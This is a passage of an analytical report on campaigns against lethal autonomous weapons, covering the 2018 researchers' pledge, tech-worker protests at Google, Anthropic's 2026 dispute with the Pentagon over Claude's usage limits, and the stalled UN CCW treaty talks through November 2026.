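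The Korean university KAIST had opened a centre with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company, and the researchers feared that it would develop autonomous weapons. They threatened to stop collaborating with the whole university, not only the centre, which affected scientists who had nothing to do with Hanwha and had every reason to complain to the university's management. To satisfy the protesters, KAIST only had to state that it would not work on such weapons. Belfield published his account less than two years later and mentions no reversal, but that is too soon to show that the promise lasted. Outsiders would also struggle to check a promise that depends on what counts as "meaningful human control".

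The Maven protest took a little longer, and Google gave up more. The public learned in March 2018 that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, which the military used in choosing targets. Employees circulated their letter in April, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, but in June it announced that it would not renew the contract and published the AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's large cloud contract. The employees had won a general policy as well as the end of one project, and the policy lasted until February 2025.

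Even then, Google's employees did not see the method as a lasting solution. In August 2018 they discovered that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China, and wrote another letter. Two of the organisers warned in an email that it was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to rely on staff to fight one project after another.

### Why scarce researchers had power

Belfield attributes the victories of 2018 mainly to the bargaining power of AI specialists. He borrows a definition from labour economics, in which a party has power if it can impose losses on the other side when they fail to agree, and can avoid or bear its own. AI specialists met both conditions. Companies needed highly skilled people to work constantly on their products and could not easily replace them. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, but salaries showed that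 there were too few. People with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, so those who resigned had savings and could soon find another job. In one small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply and "researchers individually have a lot of power".

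This explains why two small protests achieved more than the pledge. The signers promised not to work on projects that mostly did not yet exist, so no employer lost anything on the day they signed. A signer could still turn the promise into a threat later by telling an employer they would resign over a particular contract. The pledge would then provide a reason for the threat and indicate how many colleagues might do the same.

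Belfield also listed what could weaken the researchers' position. Universities were training more specialists, and companies might move from research to applying what they had already developed, which would require fewer rare skills. As the profession grew, its members would not all have met at the same small conferences and might agree less. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly even after they left.

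### The Google protest of 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees published a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a classified military AI contract. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees wrote that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only if it chose to "reject any classified workloads". Otherwise, they wrote, such uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Google signed the contract almost immediately and told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

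Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, gave Fortune several reasons for the change. Layoffs have made technology workers less secure, and companies think AI may replace engineers. After Maven, Google also closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which Belfield had named as the tools employees used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the letter or even the contract, which Google had never clearly announced to them.

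Google's alternatives had also changed. In 2018, giving up Maven meant losing one contract. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms for classified work, so a refusal would have left the business to competitors, and the Pentagon had already shown with Anthropic that it was prepared to punish a supplier. In the terms of Belfield's definition, Google now had less to lose by disappointing its staff and more to lose by pleasing them. The comparison is not entirely fair to the protesters of 2026, who had fewer signatures but asked Google to make a greater sacrifice by leaving every classified project instead of one.

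Researchers at the very top may still be scarce enough to influence their companies by threatening to leave. Turner thought Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, could have stopped the deal this way. Dean had signed the pledge in 2018 and spoken publicly against the use of AI for autonomous weapons. At Turner's request, he also signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, against his own company's line. Turner tried over lunch to get him to go further, but Dean stayed at Google. The contract contains no binding limits, so Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave.

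So nobody knows whether such a threat would have worked. Turner's resignation on 9 June came after Google had signed the contract and did not change it. Other employees have tried to fix one of the weaknesses Belfield identified. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind workers in Britain began a campaign in May 2026 for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab. A union can bargain over a policy year after year without having to organise employees again for each protest.

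### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept a limit on autonomous weapons despite serious consequences. It had taken one of the July 2025 contracts and relaxed its terms for national security customers. But it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

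In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

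Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict. A federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the department's views on AI. The ruling had limited practical effect. MeriTalk noted that the judge did not require the department to keep using Claude, and the department's technology chief had said in June that about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers was complete.

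Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. On this reasoning, a supplier is a security risk because it can enforce its own limits. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably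 agree to hear the case.

Anthropic's limit has little connection with the 2018 pledge. The company started in 2021, and the limit was a term in its own contracts. The pledge's signers held that nobody should ever leave a decision to kill to a machine, while Amodei objected that today's models are not reliable enough. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and he offered to help the department with research to make them more reliable. A signer could not have made that offer without breaking the pledge, which ruled out taking part in development.

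Anthropic's conduct during the dispute confirms that its limit was narrower. While negotiating, it submitted its own proposal to the drone-swarm contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). This fit Anthropic's position if a human kept control over the attacks, but it put the company in the same competition as Musk's.

The connections that do exist came later, through the people involved. Dean, who had signed the pledge, later signed the brief for Anthropic. Google's protesters used the pledge's phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" in their letter. FLI, which had organised the pledge, took Anthropic's side on the day of Hegseth's deadline.

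### Tegmark's response

In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at several companies for opposing machines that kill without meaningful human control. He argued that people's safety and freedoms should not depend on "a company's internal policy", and that legislators should put the limits into law.

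OpenAI's actions supported his argument almost immediately. The company, which he had just praised, had publicly backed Anthropic's two limits, but before the month was over it signed its own classified contract for "all lawful use". OpenAI said the agreement protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. After protests from staff and customers, and at least one senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

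Tegmark's position is consistent with the 2018 pledge, which he welcomed as a move "from talk to action", because its signers offered their promise only as a stopgap until there were laws. The events of 2026 strengthened the case for legislation, because a government could now respond to a company that refused a contract by excluding it from other business as well.

An act of Congress against autonomous weapons could solve that problem. The department was demanding the right to every *lawful* use, so such an act would limit Google's and OpenAI's contracts without any company having to refuse anything. But the administration that demanded the clause would have to sign the act.

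### Whether a norm survived

Defenders of the pledge can accept most of this and still argue that it worked. Even if some people break a norm, it can make a kind of work embarrassing enough that a company has to justify itself, lose some employees or choose a different project. On this view, the departure of a few famous signers matters less than what everyone else now regards as normal.

Some evidence supports the defence. A year after deleting its weapons ban, Google still held an ethics review of the drone-swarm project and then withdrew from it. OpenAI insisted that it had kept its limit on autonomous weapons, and suffered for appearing to have dropped it. Even Google's permissive contract includes a sentence about human oversight, which neither side would have needed if nobody objected to autonomous weapons.

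Turner argues against it because, in his view, a pledge is worth only as much as its signers' credibility. Signers who stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to the military "teach every counterparty a lesson", which is that it can ignore the next promise too. He also says that few people outside Google were willing to enforce the norm when that meant opposing the US government. By his account, Stuart Russell agreed on stage to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but none appeared, and Yoshua Bengio stayed publicly silent. Neither man had promised in 2018 to speak out about other people's contracts, so neither broke his pledge. But a norm that no court enforces depends on respected people who are willing to criticise offenders by name.

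Turner's argument is more convincing about contracts than about weapons. The norm seems to have had some influence on projects that were recognisably weapons, as with KAIST and the swarm contest, but almost none on general-purpose models, which a company can supply for payroll, translation and targeting under a single agreement. The pledge's signers had in mind engineers who would know they were building a killer drone. By 2026, engineers were more often in the position of the DeepMind researcher who told Fortune that the things he had worked to improve might now harm people in ways he could not see.

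It is also hard to say how much of the surviving norm came from the pledge. When FLI published it, the Stop Killer Robots coalition had been campaigning for five years, most of the public already objected to the weapons, and Google's staff had won their policy a month earlier. The pledge's clearest effect is that Turner could hold Hassabis and Dean to their own words eight years later. He thought they had three honest choices: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer stood by it, or resign.

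## What states did at the United Nations

The 2018 pledge was a stopgap until governments made laws against autonomous weapons, which they have not yet done at the UN. Since Russell showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, CCW members have agreed on a set of principles, extended the talks several times and come close to opening treaty negotiations. In November 2026 they asked the expert group to draft a text by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

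### From the first expert meeting to the 2021 conference

At the expert group's first meeting, in November 2017, delegations agreed on little beyond continuing the talks the next year. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany instead proposed a non-binding political declaration affirming that humans must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks. Russell told Crowder that the two governments wanted to avoid scaring off countries with doubts about a treaty, but he didn't think they had gained much momentum. He called the decision to continue "a small victory" because any state could have blocked it under the consensus rule. When Crowder asked who was most likely to obstruct the talks, Russell named Russia.

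In November 2019, CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also agreed that anyone developing such weapons should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and that policymakers should not treat the machines as people. Russia and the United States could accept the principles because they added little to the two countries' existing obligations.

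Supporters of a treaty had their first big opportunity at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Members hold these conferences about every five years to decide what the convention should do next. FLI had released its second film two weeks earlier. The conference did not agree to open negotiations, which Russia, the United States, India and Israel, among others, opposed. It only asked the expert group to work out "possible measures". When the group next met, in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, so delegates had to hold their discussions informally.

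*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) attributes the slow progress particularly to disputes over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and as meaningful human control. The hard cases under the pledge show that these terms are difficult to define. But a government that doesn't want a treaty can also delay one by prolonging the argument over definitions.

In November 2023 the members gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, turned these elements into a "rolling text" that it revised from session to session.

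### The General Assembly and the 2026 target

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018. In his *New Agenda for Peace* of July 2023, he recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026, according to a UN text quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The instrument would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) instead described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target that states also missed.

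The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up the subject in the same year. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does. The table gives the votes for and against, and the abstentions. The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
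|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

Support for the three resolutions has been very high and about the same each time. The main change was that the United States voted for the first two and against the third. Russia opposed all three.

A vote in favour committed a government to very little. In 2023 the Assembly asked Guterres to collect states' views, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations, which took place in New York the following May. The Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations by majority vote but did not. Many governments that wanted a treaty still hoped to get one in the CCW that the main military powers would join.

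### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the members had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference whether and how to continue. In August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to use the group's text as the basis for negotiations. The group adopted its report in early September. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, said the United States and Russia had weakened the report considerably before it was adopted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it "the floor" at a forum in New York and still hoped to build on it.

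The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia kept the European Union and other observers out of the room, and that delegates met informally all week to get around its veto. On the opening day, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

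Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a more cautious proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. On Wednesday the International Committee of the Red Cross issued another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve human control over the use of force.

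From Thursday the majority lost ground phrase by phrase. Løvold's account makes it possible to follow the changes almost hour by hour.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
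| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework. By two in the morning, the majority had given up the guarantee of a binding text. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed over the next hour and a half. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

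Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-CCW states, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

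### Who resisted binding rules

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It cited its own 2024 paper, in which it wrote that the expert group had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's legal argument has some merit, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Most governments replied that the law was not designed for machines that make targeting decisions. It does not specify how much a commander must know about what the weapon will hit, so each government can decide that for its own weapons.

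The United States preferred voluntary norms. It told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it remained reluctant to accept a treaty. Løvold groups the United States with Russia and writes that both got what they wanted. But diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The result fits the diplomats' account a little better, because the United States had asked for five years of work on optional guidelines and settled for two years of work on a text that might become binding.

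States would probably not have agreed on a treaty mandate even if Russia had cooperated. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. The two governments had proposed a declaration in 2017 for much the same purpose, to keep reluctant states involved.

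A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which supported the treaty, also softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. If they had refused, the expert group would have had no mandate for 2027, which might have pushed them to start negotiating a treaty elsewhere, without the main military powers.

### Whether the new mandate is progress

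Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the outcome. Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Thöni said the group should now work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). His reading of the mandate is optimistic, because delegates had just removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from it.

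The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the deal a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could also focus on what it lacked. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that tired negotiators said the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still produce something.

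The expert group's mandates partly support the Swiss view, because each task was more concrete than the last. The members asked the group for possible measures in 2021, the elements of an instrument in 2023, and the instrument itself in 2026. But the campaign has sought a binding result since 2013, and by that measure the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots have the stronger argument. The members have never agreed that the result should be binding, and any one of them can still prevent that in 2028.

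### Why the counts of supporting states differ

Campaigners have published several counts of the governments that support their position. These counts measure different things, so the rise from 26 states in April 2018 to 98 in November 2026 does not necessarily mean that support grew rapidly.

| Number | Date | What a state did to be counted |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | April 2018 | Called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons |
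| 30 | Later list on the pledge's web page | Called for a ban |
| 76 | September 2026 | Supported negotiations based on the expert group's text |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument, or was open to negotiating one, at the review conference |
| 130 | September 2026 | Had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 163 | October 2026 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution |

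The groups of 26 and 30 states wanted a ban, whereas a binding instrument can be much weaker. It might prohibit a few weapons and regulate the rest, as Guterres proposed, so a government can support one while planning to buy autonomous weapons that meet the rules. The number of states that want a complete ban may therefore have grown by far less than the increase from 26 to 98.

The figure of 98 states is also imprecise. Stop Killer Robots described all 98 in its headline as supporting a binding instrument, whereas Jurist describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiations. A delegation open to negotiating may still reject the result.

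Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project, compiled the counts of 130 and 76 states. The 130 must include states outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. Those states can vote in the General Assembly but have no say in a CCW decision. The 76 is the most useful count for judging the chances of the November proposal, because those governments had accepted a particular text as a starting point. Seventy of them were CCW members, or 55 per cent of the membership. However, some of the 76 had not endorsed a legal instrument, so the group was divided on the most important question in Geneva.

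All these counts come from campaigners, who want them to be high. But the Guardian also reported that more than 100 states were pushing for new law, and Thöni's compromise started from the premise that most states favoured a treaty. Support is broad but weakest among the governments with the most advanced weapons. The total doesn't show this because it counts Panama and the United States as one state each.

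### What China endorsed

China was one of the 26, and campaigners often mention it as the exception among the major military powers. In April 2018 its delegation told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development or production, which the pledge's signers later renounced along with their use.

China also defined the weapons very narrowly. In a working paper that month, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal; no human intervenes at any stage; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills indiscriminately; and it can learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect. If a weapon needs all five to qualify, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. It would probably not cover the drone in *Slaughterbots*, which kills people its owner has selected, or a drone that its operator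 could call back, even if the operator never did.

China abstained when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. At the 2026 conference it was among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. That was more than the United States offered, but it did not amount to agreement on what the protocol should contain. The only specific ban China has proposed is on the use of weapons that nobody can switch off.

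### Traces of the film and the pledge

FLI continued to gain access to diplomats after Russell's presentation in 2017. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave a keynote speech at a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored the forum in New York at which Nakamitsu spoke. The other sponsors were the Red Cross, the UN human rights office, a group of former leaders called The Elders and six governments. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) names the governments as Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Four of them were among the seven governments that proposed a one-year treaty negotiation two months later. But Austria and Brazil had called for a ban by April 2018, so FLI was mostly working with governments that already agreed with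 it.

The diplomats' choice of words suggests that the coalition had more influence than the film. Nakamitsu told the forum that "killer robots", the coalition's name for the weapons, must have no place in the future. No delegate calls them slaughterbots in the reports of the November conference by ABC News, Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny. Tegmark did use the word in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), where he said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians", but in the broad sense FLI had given it in 2021. A few press quotations are a small sample, but the film's name had had nine years to catch on.

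Diplomats may have taken up the film's argument without naming the film. The 2019 principle on terrorists is consistent with that argument. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, the General Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and about their spread to non-state groups. At the 2026 forum, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, warned that the technology was becoming more accessible and would affect more than "a few technologically advanced states".

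CCW members had these concerns before *Slaughterbots* existed, which makes it hard to credit the film with raising them. When members set up the expert group in December 2016, their informal meetings had already produced a list of issues for it, including an arms race and the use of the weapons by non-state groups. Russell had spoken to them in 2015, and FLI's first open letter had appeared that summer, so FLI may well have helped to put these issues on the list. If so, the speech and the letter were responsible, and the film repeated a message that the diplomats had already heard. The best-documented reaction from a diplomat to Russell's 2017 presentation is the Russian ambassador's complaint about science fiction.

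The timing of states' calls for a ban is a rough test of the film's influence. By the coalition's count, 19 states had called for one by December 2016, 22 by the end of the November 2017 meeting and 26 by April 2018. States joined at about five a year both before and after December 2016. The pace then slowed, with only four more joining by the end of 2019. It should have picked up in 2018 and 2019 if the film had changed many governments' minds. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined in the week of the screening, but foreign ministries usually prepare such positions well before a meeting. Interviews with the officials who wrote them could show whether the film influenced them.

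The pledge had a clearer documented effect outside the UN. In September 2018 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution urging EU governments to work towards negotiations on a ban. Among other documents, the resolution cited the two open letters and the pledge, which 240 technology organisations and more than 3,000 individuals had signed by late that summer. Members of the Parliament evidently thought the names would strengthen their case.

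Most of the later growth in support had other causes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* traces the UN's interest to campaigners who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and to a UN rapporteur who called for a moratorium in 2013. The Stop Killer Robots coalition then lobbied delegations at meeting after meeting. In May 2021 the Red Cross, which has unusual authority with governments as the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulating the rest. States that would never accept a total ban could support this proposal, and Guterres's 2023 plan has the same two parts.

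The use of drones in war probably influenced states more than any campaigner did. Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference that these were "not weapons of the future" because armies were already using them. Russell needed computer graphics in 2017 to show diplomats what he feared, but by 2026 a delegate could point to Ukraine instead.

The evidence supports only a small contribution from *Slaughterbots* to a process that others had started and that the wars then sped up. The film may also have helped in ways that left no record. A delegate may have understood the danger sooner because of it, or FLI's fame may have helped it gain a place beside the Red Cross in New York.

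### Russell's forecast

In December 2017, Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. That period ends in December 2027, when the expert group will be halfway through its new mandate, so a ban through the CCW by then is practically impossible. States could try outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in the negotiations on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Even if they had begun on the day the conference ended, they would not finish until February 2028, and governments would then need time to ratify the treaty.

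Russell will almost certainly prove right, though "less than 50/50" was an easy forecast to meet because it also covers odds of one in a hundred. His more specific judgements are more impressive. He identified Russia as the most likely obstructor nine years before it blocked the agenda. He also told Crowder that states might settle for something weaker, perhaps an informal moratorium modelled on the Pentagon's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2023 the United States did launch a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 states endorsed it. But the good practices it sets out are voluntary, and its signatories did not agree to stop building any weapons.

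Russell had hoped that such measures would give states time to work towards a treaty. His partial ban might have allowed autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat, where he saw less danger of mass killing. The expert group could still draft a ban like that by 2028. The seven states that wanted a treaty within a year would have finished in November 2027, a few weeks before Russell's ten years ended.

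## What earlier weapons bans suggest about the campaign's strategy

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines shows that states can negotiate quickly when they want to. After the CCW failed to agree on a ban, a group of governments and campaigners negotiated one outside it in 14 months, and 122 countries signed it that December. Several leaders of that campaign later helped run Stop Killer Robots and used many of the same methods. FLI preferred the ban on biological weapons as a precedent.

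### The landmine campaign as a model

Six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1996 it had 600 members in more than 40 countries. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) was published eight days before Russell showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva. It attributes the landmine campaign's success to strong leadership, publicity from casualty figures and the help of Princess Diana, the simple legal argument that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and access to governments through UN meetings.

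Stop Killer Robots had all four to some degree. Jody Williams, who had led the landmine campaign, was among its leaders, and like that campaign it relied on the principle of distinction and lobbied delegates at the CCW. Horowitz and Macdonald still expected it to have a harder time. Everyone knew roughly what a landmine was, so states could agree on a ban and settle the definition later, whereas "autonomous weapon" might cover so much that they would need the definition first. Landmines had also maimed thousands of people whose photographs shamed governments, and nobody could yet point to a victim of an autonomous weapon. They thought the most important difference might be that by the 1990s the major armies had newer ways to do what mines did, whereas autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles or keep fighting when radio links fail. Governments are wary of giving up a weapon before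 they know how useful it will be.

*Slaughterbots* seems to have been an attempt to make up for the lack of real victims to show. The landmine campaign had photographs of people who had lost a leg, while Russell and FLI used actors playing students. Fictional victims can frighten an audience, but a hostile diplomat can dismiss them as science fiction, as the Russian ambassador did.

### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

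In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer added a second successful ban to the comparison. In 1995 CCW members had banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had adopted them. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members had helped start the opposition to autonomous weapons, so the criticism came from someone sympathetic to the campaign.

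Rosert and Sauer look at three groups of factors, which concern the issue, the actors and the institution. The issue factors are whether campaigners have a simple, concrete and emotional message and can attach it to a rule that states already accept. The actor factors are whether influential organisations adopt the cause, and how they lobby, shame and form coalitions with governments. The institutional factors are the features of the body in which states negotiate, especially its voting rules.

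| Factor | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which sound futuristic |
| Existing legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | No indiscriminate weapons | Human control, not yet a binding principle |
| Evidence of harm | Few victims, but anyone can imagine blindness | Hospital data and photographs | No victims and no typical injury |
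| Type of weapon | Easy to recognise | Easy to recognise | A function that almost any weapon could have |
| Main organisations | Red Cross, later Human Rights Watch | Both, with over 1,000 other groups | Human Rights Watch and a coalition of 160 groups |
| Main methods | Expert meetings and quiet persuasion | Photographs, celebrities and lists that shamed states | Online campaigning, experts' letters and briefings for diplomats |
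| Leading governments | Sweden and France, later the United States | Canada | No clear leader; 30 states wanted a ban |
| Where states negotiated | CCW, by consensus | Outside the UN, with a two-thirds vote if needed | CCW, by consensus |

The campaign against autonomous weapons did well on the factors concerning actors. Rosert and Sauer thought it went wrong by treating autonomy as a type of weapon. A landmine is a recognisable object, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and the same drone may switch between modes during a flight. This makes it hard to draw the clear line between good and bad weapons that a stigma depends on.

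The laser case also shows how much a major power can help. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and persuaded governments that deliberate blinding was inhumane. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading the effort, and adopted its own policy against using the weapons. The US also got a narrower text than some European governments wanted. The protocol covers lasers designed to blind but not those that blind by accident, so armies kept their rangefinders and target markers.

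### Their advice, and how it has held up

Rosert and Sauer made three recommendations:

- base the case on human dignity, because better software may solve the problem of telling soldiers from civilians;
- ask for a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, in place of a ban on a type of weapon;
- stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote, which the convention allows even though members traditionally work by consensus.

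Opinion research gives the dignity argument some support. In the Ipsos surveys, two-thirds of opponents of autonomous weapons said machines should not be allowed to kill. But Jungherr and colleagues found that this objection had much less influence on people's views than whether they thought AI was good for society, so the argument may work best on people who already agree with it.

On the second point, campaigners have moved in the direction Rosert and Sauer suggested. Stop Killer Robots now tallies supporters of a binding instrument, which can combine prohibitions with rules on human control.

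The third has not happened. CCW members still made decisions by consensus in November 2026, when their conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A majority vote would get past Russia's objections, but Russia could then refuse to join the resulting protocol, leaving states with much the same treaty as if they had negotiated outside the CCW.

Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because they thought too few states would follow. They cited a theory that a new norm spreads rapidly once about a third of all states, including some influential ones, support it. The campaign has passed that number, roughly 64 states, if one accepts its count of 98. When earlier campaigns left the CCW, they had far fewer supporters. Only 14 states supported a landmine ban at the CCW's 1995 conference, and by Rosert and Sauer's own account only 25 supported the declaration that preceded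 the cluster munitions treaty. The campaign's more serious problem was a lack of leadership from governments. Canada and Norway invited other states to negotiate the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, while the seven governments that wanted quick negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026 proposed to hold them inside the CCW.

### Simple bans and complicated rules

A later study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), casts doubt on the advice to replace a ban with a duty of human control. It examined a much larger set of agreements, including many that failed, and concluded that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether it is workable. States want it when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. To be workable, it needs clear limits that states can obey and check, and preferably few states whose cooperation is essential.

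Clear limits were usually total bans. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other, but their restraint over bombing cities collapsed. Both had accepted President Roosevelt's appeal in 1939 to spare civilians, and Hitler at first reserved for himself any decision to bomb British cities for terror. In August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, explain that enemies can both recognise a rule of "no gas" without negotiating. A rule that allows bombs on a factory but not on the houses next to it leads to accidents and disputes, and each side then believes it is only retaliating.

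A rule requiring "meaningful human control" has the same weakness as the bombing rules, because it allows a weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others. An army would have to judge from a distance whether an enemy operator had thought about a target for long enough. But Rosert and Sauer could answer that "no autonomous weapons" only seems simpler, because states disagree about which weapons it covers.

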